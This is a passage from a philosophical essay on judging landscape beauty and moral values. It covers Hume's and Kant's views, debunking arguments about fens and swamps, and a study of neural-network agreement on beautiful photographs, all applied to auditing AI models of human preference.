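Hume's mixed position is the most useful one for an audit. An auditor who adopts it can discount careless votes as errors. But if there is a lasting difference between people who prefer moors and people who prefer woods, the auditor expects the model to represent both preferences instead of averaging them.

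Even if Hume or Carlson is right, existing expert rules may do a poor job of correcting public preferences. The Bureau of Land Management's form gives flat land the lowest score for landform and awards nothing for ecological richness as such, so it would probably rate the fen low, as the public does. Marsh objects that officials in England now assess natural beauty by six factors, including wildness and tranquillity, without explaining why they use those six. Hume's story suggests a fairer procedure, in which experts who want to overrule the public point to something that people missed. If people then look again and notice it, the experts are vindicated, as the wine tasters were when the key was found in the cask. If visitors still find the fen dull after a good guide has shown them around, the experts may be right, but the public has little reason to believe them.

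### Whether origins undermine a preference

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief or preference by explaining where it came from. Rolston wonders whether humans have an inherited aversion to swamps, as some people have claimed for snakes and spiders. Suppose they do, because ancestors who avoided stagnant water caught fewer diseases. Natural selection would then have produced the dislike whether or not swamps merit appreciation, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the dislike would be no evidence about their merit. The same reasoning applies to an inherited liking for lakes or savanna, so the argument can't be used only against the preferences one wants to discredit.

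The same argument can be made about cultural origins. If British people admire mountains because painters and travellers made them fashionable, they might have admired fens had the fashion been different. Rolston points out that the Cajuns of Louisiana and the Marsh Arabs of southern Iraq cherished the wetlands they depended on. Their affection may reflect their livelihoods as much as the wetlands' merits.

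Neither argument matters to a model of liking, which only has to predict what people enjoy. For a model of merit, the reply to the debunking argument depends on what merit is. The argument assumes that a landscape could have merit that human responses do not reflect. On Hume's account, beauty depends on what pleases people with sound faculties. Natural selection helped shape those faculties, so it helped determine what is beautiful, and there is no separate fact about beauty that evolved preferences could fail to match. The argument therefore most threatens realists, who think that beauty does not depend on anyone's response.

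Another reply is that the argument would discredit every taste, including the ecologist's. Scarbrough notes that modern theories of nature appreciation gained ground around the 1970s, when the environmental movement was in full swing. Rolston's love of swamps has a cultural history too. But some ways of acquiring a taste are better than others. A person can copy a fashion without looking closely at anything, or learn through practice to notice real differences, as Hume's wine tasters did. Both tastes come from culture, but only the copied one would have been the same whatever the object was like. An auditor therefore has to ask what the process that formed a preference responded to, because classifying the preference as "evolved" or "cultural" doesn't show this.

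A successful debunking argument only removes a piece of evidence. It would show that people's dislike of fens is no reason to think fens ugly, but someone like Rolston would still have to show that fens are beautiful.

### Do neural networks agree about beauty?

A realist might look for support from observers that did not evolve. Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, offers evidence of this kind from neural networks. Pictures that a network represents by similar lists of numbers are neighbours. To compare networks $A$ and $B$, a researcher finds each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours in both and calculates the average overlap,

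$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $N_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of picture $i$ in network $A$. If four of a sunset's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the sunset contributes 0.4.

Rusnak compared a network called DINOv2 with four others, using photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality. Alignment between DINOv2 and the other networks was distinctly higher for photographs rated as beautiful than for ugly or middling ones. Rusnak takes this to imply that the form of beautiful images has a real basis and does not only reflect socially constructed values. This is a moderate realism, since Rusnak thinks beauty is grounded in both the physical world and human culture.

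The main rival explanation is that the networks agree because they learned from similar pictures. Rusnak tested several versions of it. One network had learned almost entirely from Chinese data and showed the same pattern. Another had learned from images without captions or labels, so nobody had told it which were beautiful. Rusnak also measured how far the photographs were from those in ImageNet and found that the beautiful ones were generally farther away, so familiarity with ImageNet doesn't explain the result.

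Rusnak varied the number of classes in samples from ImageNet and showed that a narrower range of subjects also raises alignment, so the beautiful photographs might have had an advantage if they were mostly sunsets and faces. To rule this out, Rusnak kept only one image per predicted subject in each group. The difference in alignment remained in this test, which also included a collection of mainly Asian art rated by Chinese people.

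These controls make the simplest versions of the rival explanation unlikely, but they don't rule out the most plausible one. Rusnak points out that people largely choose which photographs to take and upload by how good they look. Networks trained in China and the United States could therefore both have learned from many careful pictures of sunsets and few of ditches. Removing the captions doesn't remove this selection, because people made it when they chose the pictures. The comparison with ImageNet is also only indirect evidence about networks that learned from other, larger collections.

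Clarity could also explain the result. Photographs with low ratings may more often be blurred, dark or cluttered, and networks could disagree about them because their content is hard to identify. Keeping one image per subject doesn't solve this, since the program that identifies subjects assigns one to unclear pictures too. A stronger experiment would match the photographs for sharpness and clarity, and use networks trained on images that nobody had selected for their looks, such as pictures from satellites or cameras fixed to vehicles. If alignment still rose with beauty, shared human taste in the training data would be a much weaker explanation.

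Even that result would not establish realism about beauty. Two networks can group the same sunsets together without either ranking sunsets above ditches, so their alignment doesn't show agreement about value. Human ratings also determined which photographs counted as beautiful. The experiment would therefore show only that pictures people like share some structure that networks can detect. Hume could accept this, since he believed that certain qualities are naturally fitted to please, and still deny that anything would be beautiful if nobody were there to be pleased.

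### Moral values

Hume and Kant both treated moral judgements differently from judgements of taste. Hume excused odd customs in ancient poems, such as princesses fetching water from the spring, but thought readers should not even try to share the feelings of a poet who described cruelty without condemning it. Kant held that judgements about what is good, like judgements of beauty, claim to be valid for everyone. But he thought they rest on concepts, so people can support them with reasons in a way that they can't for beauty.

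The distinction between liking, reflective endorsement and merit carries over to morality, where it matters more. If most people in a target population approve of cruelty to outsiders, a model that predicts their approval has learned structure but is still wrong about how to treat outsiders. An auditor can't excuse it as a model of local taste. The Deep Value Benchmark doesn't address this problem because it tests whether a model follows a user's values, not whether those values are good.

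Some moral differences may be blameless, such as how formally to address one's elders. But an auditor would need to argue in each case that the difference is blameless, whereas a preference for moors over woods hardly needs a defence. Hume's reply to the debunking argument is also harder to accept for morality. We may accept that different faculties would have made different landscapes beautiful, but few people would accept that cruelty would have been good if natural selection had made everyone enjoy it. A moral preference that evolved for survival therefore needs some independent justification.

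The caution about agreement between models applies at least as strongly here, because language models learn from much of the same human writing. Hume raises another problem, which is that everyone praises prudence and honesty partly because the words themselves imply praise. Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, while in a later French epic by Fénelon, Ulysses's son risks his life rather than depart from the truth. Two models could likewise endorse honesty but disagree about whether Ulysses should have lied, so an auditor would have to ask them about specific cases like his.
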